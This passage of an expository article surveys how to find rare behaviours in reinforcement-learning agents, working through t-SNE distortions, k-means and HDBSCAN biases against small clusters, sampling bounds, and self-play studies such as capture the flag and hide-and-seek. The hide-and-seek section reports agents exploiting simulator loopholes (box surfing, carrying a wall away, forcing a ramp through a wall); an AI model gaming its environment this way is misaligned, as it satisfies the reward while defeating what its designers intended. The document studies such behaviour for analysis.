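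The method also needs a path through some space. If that path runs through physical space, the method wouldn't detect that a hider has stopped to lock a box. Remman and Lekkas applied it to paths through the policy's internal signals, so a cut marks a change in how the network responds.

Neural networks can learn where to cut, too. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use a kind of autoencoder that has a limited vocabulary. At each step, the encoder turns the recent states and actions into a list of numbers z. The program replaces z with the closest entry in a learned codebook c_1, …, c_N:

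q(z) = the entry c_i with the smallest ‖z − c_i‖²

The decoder then has to predict the following states from these entries alone. Training reduces the prediction error plus a second term, which keeps the encoder's output and the codebook entries close together:

loss = Σ ‖s_t − ŝ_t‖² + α · (distance between z and its codebook entry)

where ŝ_t is the predicted state and α sets the balance. Small variations can give the same behavior different codes, so the team groups the codes again, using how often one follows another and how far apart they are. A segment lasts until the agent moves to a code from another group, so it can have any length.

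In the submarine game Seaquest, this produced segments such as moving left, moving right and refilling oxygen. In a small maze, it separated crossing lava from being stuck at a wall. But several groups were just "exploration", and the team found some groups hard to interpret. In the published version, Rishav and colleagues report that people preferred explanations based on these segments to those based on whole trajectories.

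The number of codes matters for rare behavior because a maneuver without its own code gets the nearest common one. In the maze, codebooks with 16, 32, 64 and 128 entries all gave nearly the same prediction error, and the team chose 16 because much of the larger codebooks went unused. An analyst therefore can't tell from a low average error whether a rare maneuver has its own code.

### Why maps of trajectories can mislead

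An embedding may have thousands of dimensions, so people often reduce it to two and plot the result. Each dot is a trajectory, a segment or an action, and clusters seem to appear as separate groups of dots.

Principal component analysis (PCA) makes such a map by keeping the directions in which the data vary most and dropping the others. A rare strategy may therefore be missing from the map unless it differs greatly from the rest. Suppose 10 of 1,000 episodes differ from the others by 5 units in one direction. This gives that direction a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 25, or about 0.25. If ordinary differences give two other directions a variance of 1, the map will show those two and omit the one that separates the rare strategy. If the ten episodes differ by 20 units instead, the variance is about 4 and they will be easy to see.

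A more popular method, t-SNE, tries to keep neighbors together. It first gives each point i a set of probabilities that express how close the other points are:

p(j | i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²)

The program sets the width σ_i separately for each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbors, a setting called the perplexity. It then arranges the dots so that closeness on the map, measured with 1 / (1 + distance²), matches these probabilities as well as possible.

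The sizes of groups on a t-SNE map and the gaps between them are unreliable. Because σ_i adapts to each point's surroundings, a tight group and a loose one can look equally large. The gaps are unreliable because adding the same constant C to every squared distance doesn't change the map, since the factor exp(−C / 2σ_i²) appears in both the top and bottom of the fraction and cancels. For example, if squared distances are 1 within two groups and 9 between them, the distance between groups is three times the distance within them. Once 1,000 is added to every squared distance, the distance between groups is only 0.4% larger than the distance within them, but both data sets can produce the same two clear islands. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) use this property in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* to prove that the islands on a map don't show how well separated the groups are.

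t-SNE can also fail to show clear groups in the data. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) presents data sets where this happens, and changing the perplexity didn't help.

The most worrying result for rare strategies is that t-SNE can hide outliers. Each point's neighbor probabilities add up to 1 however isolated the point is, so t-SNE has to put it near something. Bergam and colleagues prove that on a map with many points, the gap between one point and the rest can't be much more than 3.3 times the width of the rest, even if the real gap is a million times that width. In practice, the gap was usually less than 0.2 times the width. When they mapped 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the others. A strategy that an agent uses in 1% of its episodes could disappear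 in the same way. A group of ten rare episodes can't fill a neighborhood of 30, so t-SNE also pulls them toward common ones.

PaCMAP, which Remman and Lekkas used, is designed to preserve the overall layout as well as the neighborhoods. It pulls together nearest neighbors and some moderately close pairs, and pushes apart pairs that aren't neighbors. Bergam and colleagues didn't test PaCMAP, but they found some of the same problems in UMAP, another popular method. PaCMAP shares at least one relevant feature with UMAP, in that both give every point the same number of nearest neighbors. With ten neighbors each, every member of a group of five has at least six neighbors outside the group.

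If the program clusters the data after reducing its dimensions, the choice of reduction method can change the clusters. Remman and Lekkas found 17 clusters in the original 64-dimensional data and 42 after PaCMAP reduced it to 13 dimensions. They set the number of neighbors by checking which two-dimensional map separated the data most clearly, which favors settings that exaggerate gaps. Zhong and colleagues chose t-SNE over PCA, UMAP, PaCMAP and one other method because its clusters were the easiest to interpret, but that doesn't make them the most accurate. They also copied points from smaller groups of agents or tasks until all groups were the same size, so the area of a cluster on the map doesn't show how common an action is in the pooled data.

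One safeguard is to read the actions behind the dots, as Zhong and colleagues do. Another is to check the distances in the full embedding. Bergam and colleagues started with measurements of 2,638 cells and built a fake data set with a nearly identical t-SNE map but far weaker groups. A plot of the original distances made the difference in grouping obvious.

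## How are groups formed, and what happens to rare strategies?

A program that can measure the distance between two trajectories still needs a rule for forming groups. The common rules treat a handful of unusual trajectories very differently. In the example of the thousand episodes with two forks, each episode can be pictured as a point. The two common strategies, left-up and right-down, form clouds of 495 points each, far apart. The ten rare left-down episodes lie close together, some distance from the left-up cloud.

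### k-means

K-means divides the points into k clusters, where the analyst chooses k in advance. scikit-learn's *Clustering*, the guide to a popular software library, describes three steps:

1. Pick k starting centers, for example k random points.
2. Assign every point to its nearest center.
3. Move each center to the average of its points.

The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the centers barely move. This gradually lowers the total cost:

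cost = Σ ‖x − center of x's cluster‖², summed over all points x

K-means can settle on a grouping that doesn't minimize the total squared distance between points and their centers, so people usually run it several times from different starting centers. A variant called k-means++ spreads out the starting centers, which makes it more likely that one falls in a small, distant group.

Every trajectory ends up in one of the k clusters, however unusual it is. McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, call this partitioning and reserve "clustering" for methods that look for natural groups and may leave some points out.

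### Why k-means absorbs small groups

Suppose the analyst asks for three clusters. Two centers go to the two common clouds. The third can go to the rare episodes, or it can split one common cloud in half, leaving the rare episodes grouped with whichever center is nearest. K-means is meant to find the arrangement with the smaller sum of squared distances between episodes and their centers.

Let each common strategy have n episodes, spread along one axis in a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation s. Let the m rare episodes be nearly identical and lie at distance d from the middle of one common cloud. Leaving them in that cloud's cluster adds this much to the cost:

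n · m / (n + m) · d²

The alternative is to leave a common cloud whole. Each half of a bell curve has its average at a distance of s · √(2/π), or about 0.8s, from the middle. Replacing one center in the middle with two centers at those averages therefore saves

n · (2/π) · s²

which is 64% of that cloud's cost. The rare episodes get their own cluster only if leaving them with their neighbors would cost more than the split would save. Dividing both sides by n gives

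d/s > √( (2/π) · (n + m) / m )

For n = 495 and m = 10, the rare episodes have to be 5.7 standard deviations away. The rarer the strategy, the further away it has to be:

| Rare strategy's share of all episodes | Distance needed for its own cluster |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9s |
| 1% | 5.7s |
| 0.1% | 18s |
| 0.05% | 25s |

A group at 5s would look completely separate on a plot, but k-means would still split an ordinary strategy in two instead of giving the rare one its own cluster. Recording more episodes doesn't help, because the formula depends only on proportions.

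The calculation assumes that the program finds the grouping with the lowest total error, that the common clouds are far apart and equal in size, and that the rare group lies at right angles to the direction in which the clouds spread. If it lies along that direction, the threshold for ten episodes rises to about 6.7s, because half of a split cloud can then share its center with the rare group with less added error. If the clouds spread in several directions, s refers to the widest one.

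The result also depends on how the trajectories are described. If the description records only the two turns, all left-up episodes are identical, s is zero, and k-means can find all three groups. If it also includes features such as episode length, ordinary variation in length can be wide enough that k-means uses the third center to split episodes by length instead of finding the third group.

Researchers have long known about this bias. Xiong, Wu and Chen (2006), in *K-means clustering versus validation measures*, found that the standard deviation of k-means cluster sizes tended to be between 0.3 and 1.0 times the average size. If an agent uses one strategy in 960 episodes and four others in 10 each, the ratio is about 2, well above that range.

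*Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (He, 2024) explains k-means' bias toward clusters of similar size with a formula for two clusters. Minimizing the cost is the same as maximizing N₁ · N₂ · ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖², where N₁ and N₂ are the cluster sizes and μ₁ and μ₂ are their centers. With 1,000 episodes, an even division gives N₁ · N₂ = 250,000, while a division into 990 and 10 gives 9,900. The uneven division therefore has the lower cost only if its centers are at least about five times as far apart as those of the even division.

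K-means can misassign points even when no group is very rare. *Expectation Distance-based Distributional Clustering for Noise-Robustness* (2021) reports that k-means reached only 73% accuracy on three visibly separate groups of 2,000, 500 and 500 points. Fuzzy k-means, which gives each point partial membership in every cluster, doesn't solve this. According to *Effect of cluster size distribution on clustering* (2020), it is even more biased toward equal-sized clusters than k-means.

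Shortcuts that make k-means faster can also remove small clusters, even when the k-means objective favors keeping them. *Small Is Not Dead* (Weiss, 2026) studies a fast version in FAISS, a library for large collections of embeddings. At regular intervals, this version deletes every cluster with less than a tenth of the average number of points and reuses its center to split a large cluster. In the example with the forks, the average is 333 points, so a cluster of ten would be far below the limit of about 33.

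Weiss tested this on 20 groups of 2,000 points and three distant groups of 80. K-means++ gave each small group a center at the start, but after five passes through the data the program had deleted all three centers in all ten repetitions. When Weiss changed the rule to delete a small cluster only if another center is nearby, the program kept all three every time. The change made no difference on three collections of embeddings, where the small clusters were all close to others. The original rule may therefore do little harm on many embeddings, but an analyst looking for rare strategies has no reason to risk it.

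### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture model describes the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. Each cloud j has a center μ_j, a covariance Σ_j that gives its size and shape, and a share α_j of the points. In principle, the model can represent a strategy with a 1% share by setting α_j to 0.01.

The usual way to fit the model is expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps. It first calculates the probability that each point x belongs to each cloud:

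h_j(x) = α_j · P(x | μ_j, Σ_j) / Σ_i α_i · P(x | μ_i, Σ_i)

It then recalculates each cloud's center, covariance and share, weighting each point by these probabilities. K-means is the special case in which all clouds are small, round and the same size.

EM can take a long time to find a small cloud that overlaps with a large one. In *Convergence of the EM Algorithm for Gaussian Mixtures with Unbalanced Mixing Coefficients*, Naim and Gildea (2012) generated 2.5% of the points from a cloud centered at −5 and the rest from a cloud centered at 5, both with a standard deviation of 2.5. After 100 rounds, EM estimated that the small cloud was centered at −0.5 and had 5.9% of the points, and its estimate of the cloud's variance was almost four times too large. EM was nearly right after 12 rounds when the clouds had equal shares of the points, and after 23 rounds when the shares were unequal but the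 centers were at −10 and 10.

Naim and Gildea note that EM usually finds the right clusters eventually. But programs often stop when progress slows, and an analyst would then see a broad cluster that mixes the rare strategy with the edge of the common one.

Even a perfectly fitted model assigns some rare episodes to the common strategy. In the overlapping example, a point halfway between the centers has only a 2.5% probability of belonging to the small cloud, and a point at −2.3 is equally likely to belong to either cloud. About 14% of the small cloud's points fall on the large cloud's side of −2.3 and are assigned to it. Each assignment is the most probable one for that point, but together they make the rare strategy look rarer than it is.

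Fitting a cloud to a small group can also fail when the embedding is long. Ten episodes can differ from one another in at most nine independent directions, so if the embedding has 50 numbers, a cloud fitted to those ten alone has no width in at least 41 directions. Software can avoid this failure by setting a small minimum width or allowing only simple shapes, but the result then depends partly on that choice.

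### Merging from the bottom up

Hierarchical agglomerative clustering starts with each trajectory in its own cluster, merges the two closest clusters, and repeats this until only one is left. The result is a tree of merges, which the analyst can cut at any height to get more or fewer clusters. The linkage rule defines how far apart two clusters are:

| Linkage | Distance between two clusters |
|---|---|
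| Single | The shortest distance between a member of one and a member of the other |
| Complete | The longest such distance |
| Average | The average of all such distances |
| Ward | The amount that merging them adds to the k-means cost |

Ward linkage has the same problem as k-means. Merging the ten rare episodes with their 495 neighbors adds 9.8d² to the within-cluster sum of squares, and merging two halves of a common cloud adds 315s². Ward first makes the merge that adds less, so the rare episodes stay separate only if they are more than 5.7s away, as before.

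Complete linkage measures the distance between two groups by their two most distant members, so the number of rare episodes hardly matters. A bell-shaped cloud of 495 episodes is about 6.1s wide, so its two halves merge at that distance. The rare group stays separate if it is farther than that from the far end of a half, which requires d > 5.3s. This threshold is rough because real merges don't divide clouds so neatly, but it is the same for one rare episode as for ten, whereas k-means would need a distance of 18s for one. Sequeira and colleagues used complete linkage and got a cluster of only two trajectories.

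Complete linkage isn't reliable at this, though. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (Brodinova, Zaharieva and colleagues, 2017) lists it with Ward and k-means among the methods that tend toward clusters of equal size. In scikit-learn's example *Various Agglomerative Clustering on a 2D embedding of digits*, which uses images of handwritten digits, complete and Ward linkage both gave fairly even clusters. Average linkage produced a couple of small clusters. Single linkage put most of the digits into one huge cluster, many of the zeros into another, and stray points from the edges into the rest.

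Clustering methods that readily isolate unusual episodes also isolate meaningless ones. An analyst who asks for ten clusters with single linkage may get one that contains nearly everything and nine that each contain a broken recording. Single linkage can also merge two different strategies if a few intermediate episodes form a chain between them.

### HDBSCAN

HDBSCAN looks for dense regions separated by sparse ones, and the analyst doesn't have to choose the number of clusters. The documentation of hdbscan, a Python library, explains it in five steps:

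1. Find each point's core distance, which is the distance to its kth nearest neighbor. Then replace the distance between points a and b with the largest of three numbers: a's core distance, b's core distance, and the original distance. This pushes isolated points further away from everything else.
2. Connect all the points using links with the smallest possible total length.
3. Remove the links one by one, starting with the longest, so that the data break into smaller and smaller pieces.
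4. At each break, check whether both pieces have at least a minimum number of points. If so, they become two new clusters. If one piece is too small, its points simply fall out, and the larger piece continues as the same cluster.
5. Keep the clusters that last longest, as measured by their stability.

A cluster's stability is

Σ (λ_p − λ_birth), summed over its points p

where λ is 1 divided by distance, λ_birth is its value when the cluster formed, and λ_p is its value when point p left the cluster. The program keeps a cluster whole if its stability is greater than the total stability of the clusters it splits into.

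Suppose the two common strategies separate at a distance of 8, the ten rare episodes separate from their neighbors at 3, and all the groups break up at 0.5. The cluster that combines the rare episodes with their neighbors has 505 episodes and a stability of 505 × (1/3 − 1/8), or about 105. Its two parts have a total stability of 505 × (1/0.5 − 1/3), or about 842, so HDBSCAN keeps them separate. It would merge them if the rare episodes separated at a distance below 0.94. That threshold would be the same with 50 rare episodes, because the number of episodes multiplies both sides of the comparison.

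The number of rare episodes does matter once it falls below the minimum cluster size, which is 5 by default according to hdbscan's *API Reference*. Four rare episodes, for example, can't form a cluster, and their label depends on how far they are from the other episodes. If they are 10 away from all the others, they fall out before the common strategies separate, so they belong to no cluster and the program labels them as noise. If they are 3 away from the left-up episodes, they fall out of the left-up cluster after it has formed, and they keep its label with a low membership strength score.

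An analyst who reads all the noise can still miss a small group near a common strategy, because the group may be merged into that strategy's cluster. The cluster members with the lowest membership strength are therefore worth checking too. If nobody reads the noise, a rare strategy labeled as noise is as hidden as one merged into a larger cluster.

Lowering the minimum size allows smaller groups, but also more accidental ones. The best setting depends on the data. In a comparison by Zhong and colleagues, it ranged from 2 to 256 across three data sets. The library also has an option called leaf clustering, which takes the smallest clusters at the ends of the tree instead of the most stable ones. This suits a search for rare strategies better than the default, although it may also split common strategies.

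### How many clusters?

K-means, Gaussian mixtures and hierarchical clustering all leave the number of clusters to the analyst. A common approach is to try several numbers and choose the one with the best score. For example, Sequeira and colleagues tried 2 to 10 clusters and compared them by the Caliński-Harabasz score:

CH = [B / (k − 1)] / [W / (N − k)]

Here N is the number of trajectories, W is the spread within clusters, which k-means minimizes, and B measures how far the cluster centers are from the overall average, weighted by cluster size. A high score means the clusters are compact and far apart.

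Choosing the number of clusters by this score can miss a rare strategy that the clustering method would have found. In the example with the forks, suppose the common strategies are very far apart. Going from two clusters to three then barely changes B but doubles k − 1, so the score rises only if the third cluster cuts W roughly in half. For ten rare episodes, this requires a distance of about 10s. Between 5.7s and 10s, k-means set to three clusters would separate the rare episodes, but the score is higher for two clusters.

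The silhouette score starts with individual trajectories:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the trajectory's average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A value near 1 means that the trajectory is much closer to its own cluster than to any other. The score for the whole clustering is the average over all trajectories.

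Giving a rare strategy its own cluster can lower this average even if the strategy is perfectly separate. Suppose the typical distance is 1 within a common strategy, 10 between the common strategies, and 6 between the rare episodes and their neighbors. With two clusters, the average silhouette is 0.89. When the rare episodes get their own cluster, each scores nearly 1. But the nearest other cluster to the 495 neighbors is now 6 away instead of 10, so their silhouettes fall to 0.83 and the average falls to 0.87. It's safer to look at each cluster's silhouette separately.

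McInnes and Healy say that methods like the silhouette are often subjective and hard to apply in practice. Both scores also mostly reflect how well the clustering describes common strategies, which is a problem when looking for rare ones.

### Was the strategy recorded at all?

No clustering method can find a strategy that isn't in the data. If an agent uses a strategy in a share p of its episodes, the chance of seeing it at least once in N episodes is

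1 − (1 − p)^N

If a strategy appears in 0.1% of episodes, a sample of 1,000 episodes has a 63% chance of containing at least one example. The sample has only a 0.4% chance of containing at least five, the minimum for a cluster under HDBSCAN's default setting. The analyst needs about 9,150 episodes for a 95% chance of at least five examples.

The same formula gives the rule of three. If a strategy hasn't appeared in N episodes, then with 95% confidence its true share is at most about 3/N. The agent never went right and then up in the thousand episodes, but it could still do this in up to 0.3% of its episodes, or 3,000 times in a million.

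These figures assume that the episodes are independent and that the agent will keep meeting the same kinds of situation. If a strategy occurs only on one type of task, it will not appear even in a thousand runs of other tasks.

The rule of three is about a strategy that someone has already thought of. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, covers strategies that nobody has seen or imagined:

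share of future episodes with an unseen strategy ≈ (number of strategies seen exactly once) / N

If six strategies appeared once each in 1,000 episodes, about 0.6% of future episodes should show a new strategy. When many strategies appear only once, there are probably others that weren't sampled. The estimate doesn't show what the new strategies are or how many exist.

In *Semantic Feature Analysis*, three of the access-request agent's 98 final answers were each alone in a cluster, which suggests that about 3% of its future answers will be of a new kind.

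The Good-Turing estimate is only as accurate as the grouping. K-means merges most single episodes into larger clusters, and HDBSCAN's default setting never makes a cluster of one, so using their cluster sizes unchecked would put the share of unseen strategies at or near zero. Broken recordings raise the estimate, since each can look like a new strategy. To use Good-Turing properly, someone has to read the odd episodes and decide which ones show different strategies.

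### Giving rare strategies a better chance

The simplest remedy is to ask for more clusters than there are strategies. In the fork example, going from three to four doesn't help, because the extra center can split the common cloud that is still whole. But with five clusters, both common clouds can already be split in half, and splitting one into thirds reduces the clustering error much less. The ten rare episodes then need to be only about 3s away to get their own cluster, instead of 5.7s. A strategy with a 0.1% share needs about 9s instead of 18s.

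Brodinova and colleagues show the same effect on a data set with one large group and two small ones. K-means with three clusters mixed part of the large group with the small ones. With six clusters, it found both small groups and split the large one into four. Their method then merges neighboring clusters that have similar density, so the analyst doesn't have to read four versions of the same strategy. But the merging has its own thresholds, and it can merge a rare strategy into a common one that is close to it.

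The analyst can also change the mix of episodes before clustering. Stratified sampling divides the episodes by something already known, such as the task or the outcome, and takes a similar number from each part. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 episodes failed, including all ten rare ones. A sample of those 50 failures and 50 successes is 10% rare episodes, so the required distance falls to about 1.9s. This works only if the rare strategy is concentrated in one of the parts, and the analyst has to correct for the sampling before reporting how common any strategy is.

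It can also help to cluster again within each cluster, provided the program first computes a new description of the episodes in it. For instance, if the program runs PCA again on only the left-turning episodes, the large difference between left and right no longer takes up a dimension, which leaves that dimension free for the difference between up and down. Repeating k-means with k = 2 on the 505 left-turning episodes without a new description gains nothing, because the choice is still between separating the ten and splitting the 495, and the threshold is still 5.7s.

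Some methods change the clustering rule. Giving more weight to points in small clusters reduces the bias, but it also gives more influence to outliers (He). A different method from the same paper makes the points around each center repel other centers, which keeps several centers from landing in one large group. In tests on 20 data sets, it did much better than standard methods when group sizes were uneven and about as well when they were even.

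The last remedy is to read the episodes that fit their clusters worst. The R function *hdbscan* also provides an outlier score called GLOSH, which can rank the points HDBSCAN leaves unclustered when there are too many to read. Brodinova and colleagues use the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbors. This factor is about 1 inside a cluster and much higher for an isolated point.

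Outlier scores can miss a rare strategy whose episodes are very similar to one another. If the score is based on each episode's five nearest neighbors, all ten left-down episodes look normal, because their neighbors are other left-down episodes. With 20 neighbors, at least 11 must come from outside the group, so the ten stand out. Since nobody knows in advance how large the rare group is, Brodinova and colleagues average the score over a range of neighborhood sizes.

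## What has clustering shown about self-play populations?

In a self-play population, every agent's teammates and opponents are learning too, so a strategy that wins early in training may be useless later. Clustering trajectories from different stages of training can reveal strategies that the finished agents no longer use.

### Thirty agents playing capture the flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents together to play capture the flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. A player can tag an opponent, who then drops any flag and returns to base after a delay. The team with the most captures after five minutes wins. The maps vary from game to game, so memorizing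 one doesn't help much.

Each agent played about 450,000 games with and against agents of similar skill, and learned its own internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag. When an agent was clearly weaker than another, the program replaced it with a copy of the stronger one, sometimes with altered settings. Each agent's network had one part that updated at every step and another that updated once every several steps.

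To find out what the agents were doing, the team used a method modeled on research that breaks the behavior of mice into units shorter than a second:

1. They recorded 1,000 games for each agent they analyzed, with two copies of the agent playing against two scripted bots of medium skill.
2. They cut the games into two-second segments of 30 steps. For each step, they stored 56 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent was in its own base, whether it could see its teammate, and who held each flag.
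3. They trained a variational autoencoder to compress each segment into 128 numbers. This is an autoencoder whose encoder produces a small cloud of possible embeddings instead of a single point. Training keeps the clouds close to a standard bell curve, which tends to place similar segments near one another.
4. They fitted a Gaussian mixture with 32 clouds to 400,000 of these embeddings, and treated each cloud as one type of behavior.

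A game then becomes a sequence of cluster numbers. Counting how often each number occurs gives a 32-bar histogram, which the team called a behavioral fingerprint. All the agents share the same 32 clusters, so their fingerprints can be compared directly.

### Behaviors that came and went

One cluster contained camping, a tactic human players know well, in which a player waits in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear. The agents discovered it early in training. The team saw it only in agents whose networks had the slower part, not in otherwise similar agents without it.

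Another cluster showed an agent following a teammate who was carrying the flag. This behavior became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), an account published alongside the study in *Science*, attributes the decline to agents learning to divide the work better. Someone who studied only the finished agents' games would have seen little sign of the behavior.

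Defending the home base became more common toward the end of training. The agents' internal penalty for an opponent's capture had about doubled since the start, which may be the reason, but the timing alone doesn't prove that one change caused the other.

These results are good evidence that clustering can show how a repertoire develops, but weaker evidence of how complete the list is. The published chart of training covers three of the 32 clusters. Some of the others describe situations more than strategies, such as waiting to re-enter the game or walking through empty rooms.

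Rare behavior was unlikely to get its own cluster. A five-minute game contains 150 segments per player, so a two-second trick that a player uses once in ten games fills one segment in 1,500. About 270 of the 400,000 sampled segments would show it, while the average cluster had 12,500. The trick would probably get its own cluster in the mixture only if it looked very different from everything else.

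The choice of opponents also limits what the clusters can contain. A self-play agent's strategy is partly a response to the other players, but all the recorded games were against the same two bots. A defense that an agent uses only against strong attackers may therefore be missing from the data. The 56 facts also include the type of room an agent is in but not its route across the map. Two human testers studied those routes when they learned to beat the agents on one map.

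### How human were they?

Jaderberg and colleagues also made fingerprints for human players and compared them with the agents' using the Hellinger distance:

H(p, q) = √( ½ · Σ (√p_i − √q_i)² ), summed over all clusters i

Here p_i and q_i are the shares of time that two players spend in cluster i. The distance is 0 if the fingerprints are identical and 1 if the players have no behavior in common. Human play was most similar to the agents' play after 200,000 games of training, less than halfway through. According to the 2019 account, the agents overtook strong human players at around 180,000 games. They kept improving after that, but in a less human way.

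The square roots make this distance quite sensitive to rare behavior. If one player spends 1% of the time on something another never does, and they are otherwise alike, their distance is about 0.07. If they instead split their time between two common behaviors, one 50–50 and the other 51–49, their distance is only about 0.007. So the new behavior counts about ten times as much as an equally large shift between common ones, provided it has its own cluster.

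A fingerprint counts events, so it leaves out their order. The amount of data also differed between humans and agents. The 40 human participants each played nine games, seven of them in mixed teams of people and agents, so some of the difference between humans and agents may come from who they were playing.

### Describing the group and its members

When two agents work together, it helps to know both what the pair did and what each agent contributed. Omidshafiei and colleagues' model therefore gives every trajectory τ one list of numbers for the joint behavior, z_ω, and another for each agent i, z_α^i.

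The model treats a trajectory as if it came about in stages. The joint behavior makes certain individual behaviors likely, and each agent then chooses its actions based on the current state and its own list. To learn the lists, encoder networks read the whole trajectory, and another network tries to reproduce the agents' actions. Training maximizes the average over trajectories of

Σ log π_i(a_t^i | s_t, z_α^i) − β · [ Σ KL( q(z_α^i | τ) ‖ p(z_α^i | z_ω) ) + KL( q(z_ω | τ) ‖ p(z_ω) ) ]

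The first sum covers all steps t and agents i, and the second covers all agents. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The encoders produce the distributions q, while the distributions p represent what the model expects before it has seen the trajectory. The formula has three parts:

- **Action prediction.** The sum of logarithms is high when each agent's list makes its recorded actions likely.
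- **Agreement between levels.** The KL term for each agent is low when its list is what the joint list would lead one to expect. This connects the individual clusters to the joint ones.
- **Grouping.** The last KL term keeps the joint lists close to a mixture of eight Gaussian clouds, whose positions and sizes the model also learns.

The grouping term slightly penalizes rare behavior. If the clouds are well separated, placing a trajectory in a cloud that holds a fraction w of the trajectories adds about log(1/w) to the KL term. That is 0.7 for a cloud with half of the trajectories and 4.6 for one with 1%. But the team set β to 0.01 or less, which shrinks the difference to at most 0.04, and a small improvement in predicting the actions would outweigh it. The limit of eight clouds and the small contribution of rare trajectories to the average are probably bigger obstacles for a rare strategy.

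The number of clusters depends on the settings. In tests on a simulated cheetah, with one agent controlling the back leg and another the front, lists of eight numbers tended to give more joint clusters than lists of four, and raising β made the clusters overlap more. The most prominent clusters appeared under every setting, which gives more reason to trust common strategies than a small group that appears under only one setting.

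### Three joint behaviors instead of four

A simple game for two agents shows why the joint description matters. The map has two circular regions, A and B, and both agents receive the same reward at each step, depending on where they are:

| | Agent 1 in A | Agent 1 in B | Agent 1 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 0 in A** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent 0 in B** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 0 elsewhere** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

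Omidshafiei and colleagues ran the training 50 times and saved 20,000 trajectories. Each agent had learned two behaviors, going to A and going to B, which could combine in four ways. The joint lists formed only three main clusters, one for each combination that earns a reward. Clustering the agents separately and multiplying the cluster shares would have wrongly suggested that both agents sometimes settle in B. A state graph has the same problem in the two-fork example, where it implies a route that no episode took.

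Both agents may have gone to B in some episodes, even though there were only three main clusters. About 12% of the trajectories, or some 2,400, had returns less than half the highest observed. The team found that these were mostly random movements from early in training. Episodes in which both agents went to B and stayed there would also be in this group, where a few dozen could easily go unnoticed.

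The individual lists also help explain changes during training. In the run where the pair kept switching between two joint behaviors, agent 0 had settled on one region, and all the switching came from agent 1.

### Does the extra level make better clusters?

The team compared their model with two simpler ones. The first is a network that predicts an agent's next action, and its final internal state serves as the embedding. The second is a variational autoencoder with a joint list but no individual lists. The table gives each model's error in predicting actions and the average distance from a trajectory to the middle of its cluster, and lower is better for both.

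| Model | Three hills: action error | Three hills: distance | Two regions: action error | Two regions: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-action network | 4.8 | 0.47 | 2.9 | 0.34 |
| Autoencoder with joint list only | 6.9 | 0.18 | 5.0 | 0.16 |
| Model with both levels | 1.3 | 0.17 | 2.4 | 0.16 |

The model with both levels predicted actions best, but its clusters were no tighter than the autoencoder's. The autoencoder also found the three joint behaviors in the game with two regions, while the next-action network didn't show them clearly. The extra level mainly helps an analyst trace a joint behavior back to particular agents.

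Neither measure is very useful for detecting rare strategies. If the members of a cluster are on average 0.16 from its center, replacing 1% of them with trajectories at a distance of 1 raises the average only to 0.168. That increase would be too small to notice, since the reported variation was about ±0.10.

The team also checked whether the joint lists had kept useful information, and found that they had kept a good deal but far from all of it. In the game with three hills, the team divided the trajectories into five equal groups by how far apart the agents ended up. A small network given only the joint list picked the right group 54% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For groups based on the return, it was right 61% of the time.

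The oddest behavior came from a simulated ant with four agents, each controlling one leg. One cluster with middling returns stood apart from the others. The team inspected it and found that a single agent had learned to walk reasonably well while the other three kept their legs still. The paper doesn't report the cluster's size, so it is unclear whether the behavior was rare.

### How people noticed box surfing

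Hide-and-seek is an appealing test for clustering because box surfing surprised the researchers who built the game. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, they suspected that training was complete once the hiders were locking the ramps away. Surfing appeared hundreds of millions of games later, and the hiders learned to defend against it only after 458 million games.

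Surfing works because the simulator lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't on the ground, so it can stand on a box and take the box with it. Agents also found other loopholes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about surprising AI behavior, describes an early version of the game without outer walls, where the hiders picked up a wall and ran away forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. In the later version, hiders found they could get rid of a ramp by pushing it into a corner at just the right angle, which forced it through the wall.

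People discovered these tricks by inspecting the agents' games, but they could have seen only a tiny fraction of the games. Bowen Baker, who led the project, told Inverse that the nearly 500 million games took less than five days, which works out to more than 1,000 per second. But surfing helped the seekers win, so training made it common, and then a few games were enough to see it. Watching works much less well for a trick that stays rare. Statistics about the objects might not have revealed surfing, because building a fort also moves boxes.

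### A clustering test with known answers

OpenAI released some of its hide-and-seek policies with labels for their behavior. Omidshafiei and colleagues took four checkpoints, labeled running and chasing, fort building, ramp use, and ramp defense. They recorded 100 trajectories from each, with two hiders and two seekers, and shuffled all 400. They gave their model the agents' actions and the positions and movements of the agents, boxes, and ramp, but not the labels.

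The clusters matched the labels well, both for the whole group and for individual agents. For the seekers, running and chasing was clearly separate from the rest. Fort building and ramp defense were slightly closer together than ramp use and ramp defense, although ramp defense developed in response to ramp use. The team suggests this is because the seekers have trouble finding the hiders during both fort building and ramp defense.

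This result is encouraging because an outside team had trained the policies and the starting positions were random. But each game was labeled by the checkpoint that played it, so a ramp-use game kept its label even if the seekers never touched the ramp. The four policies may also differ in ways unrelated to their labels, such as how fast the agents move, and these differences could help separate them. The paper shows the match on a map and doesn't give an error rate.

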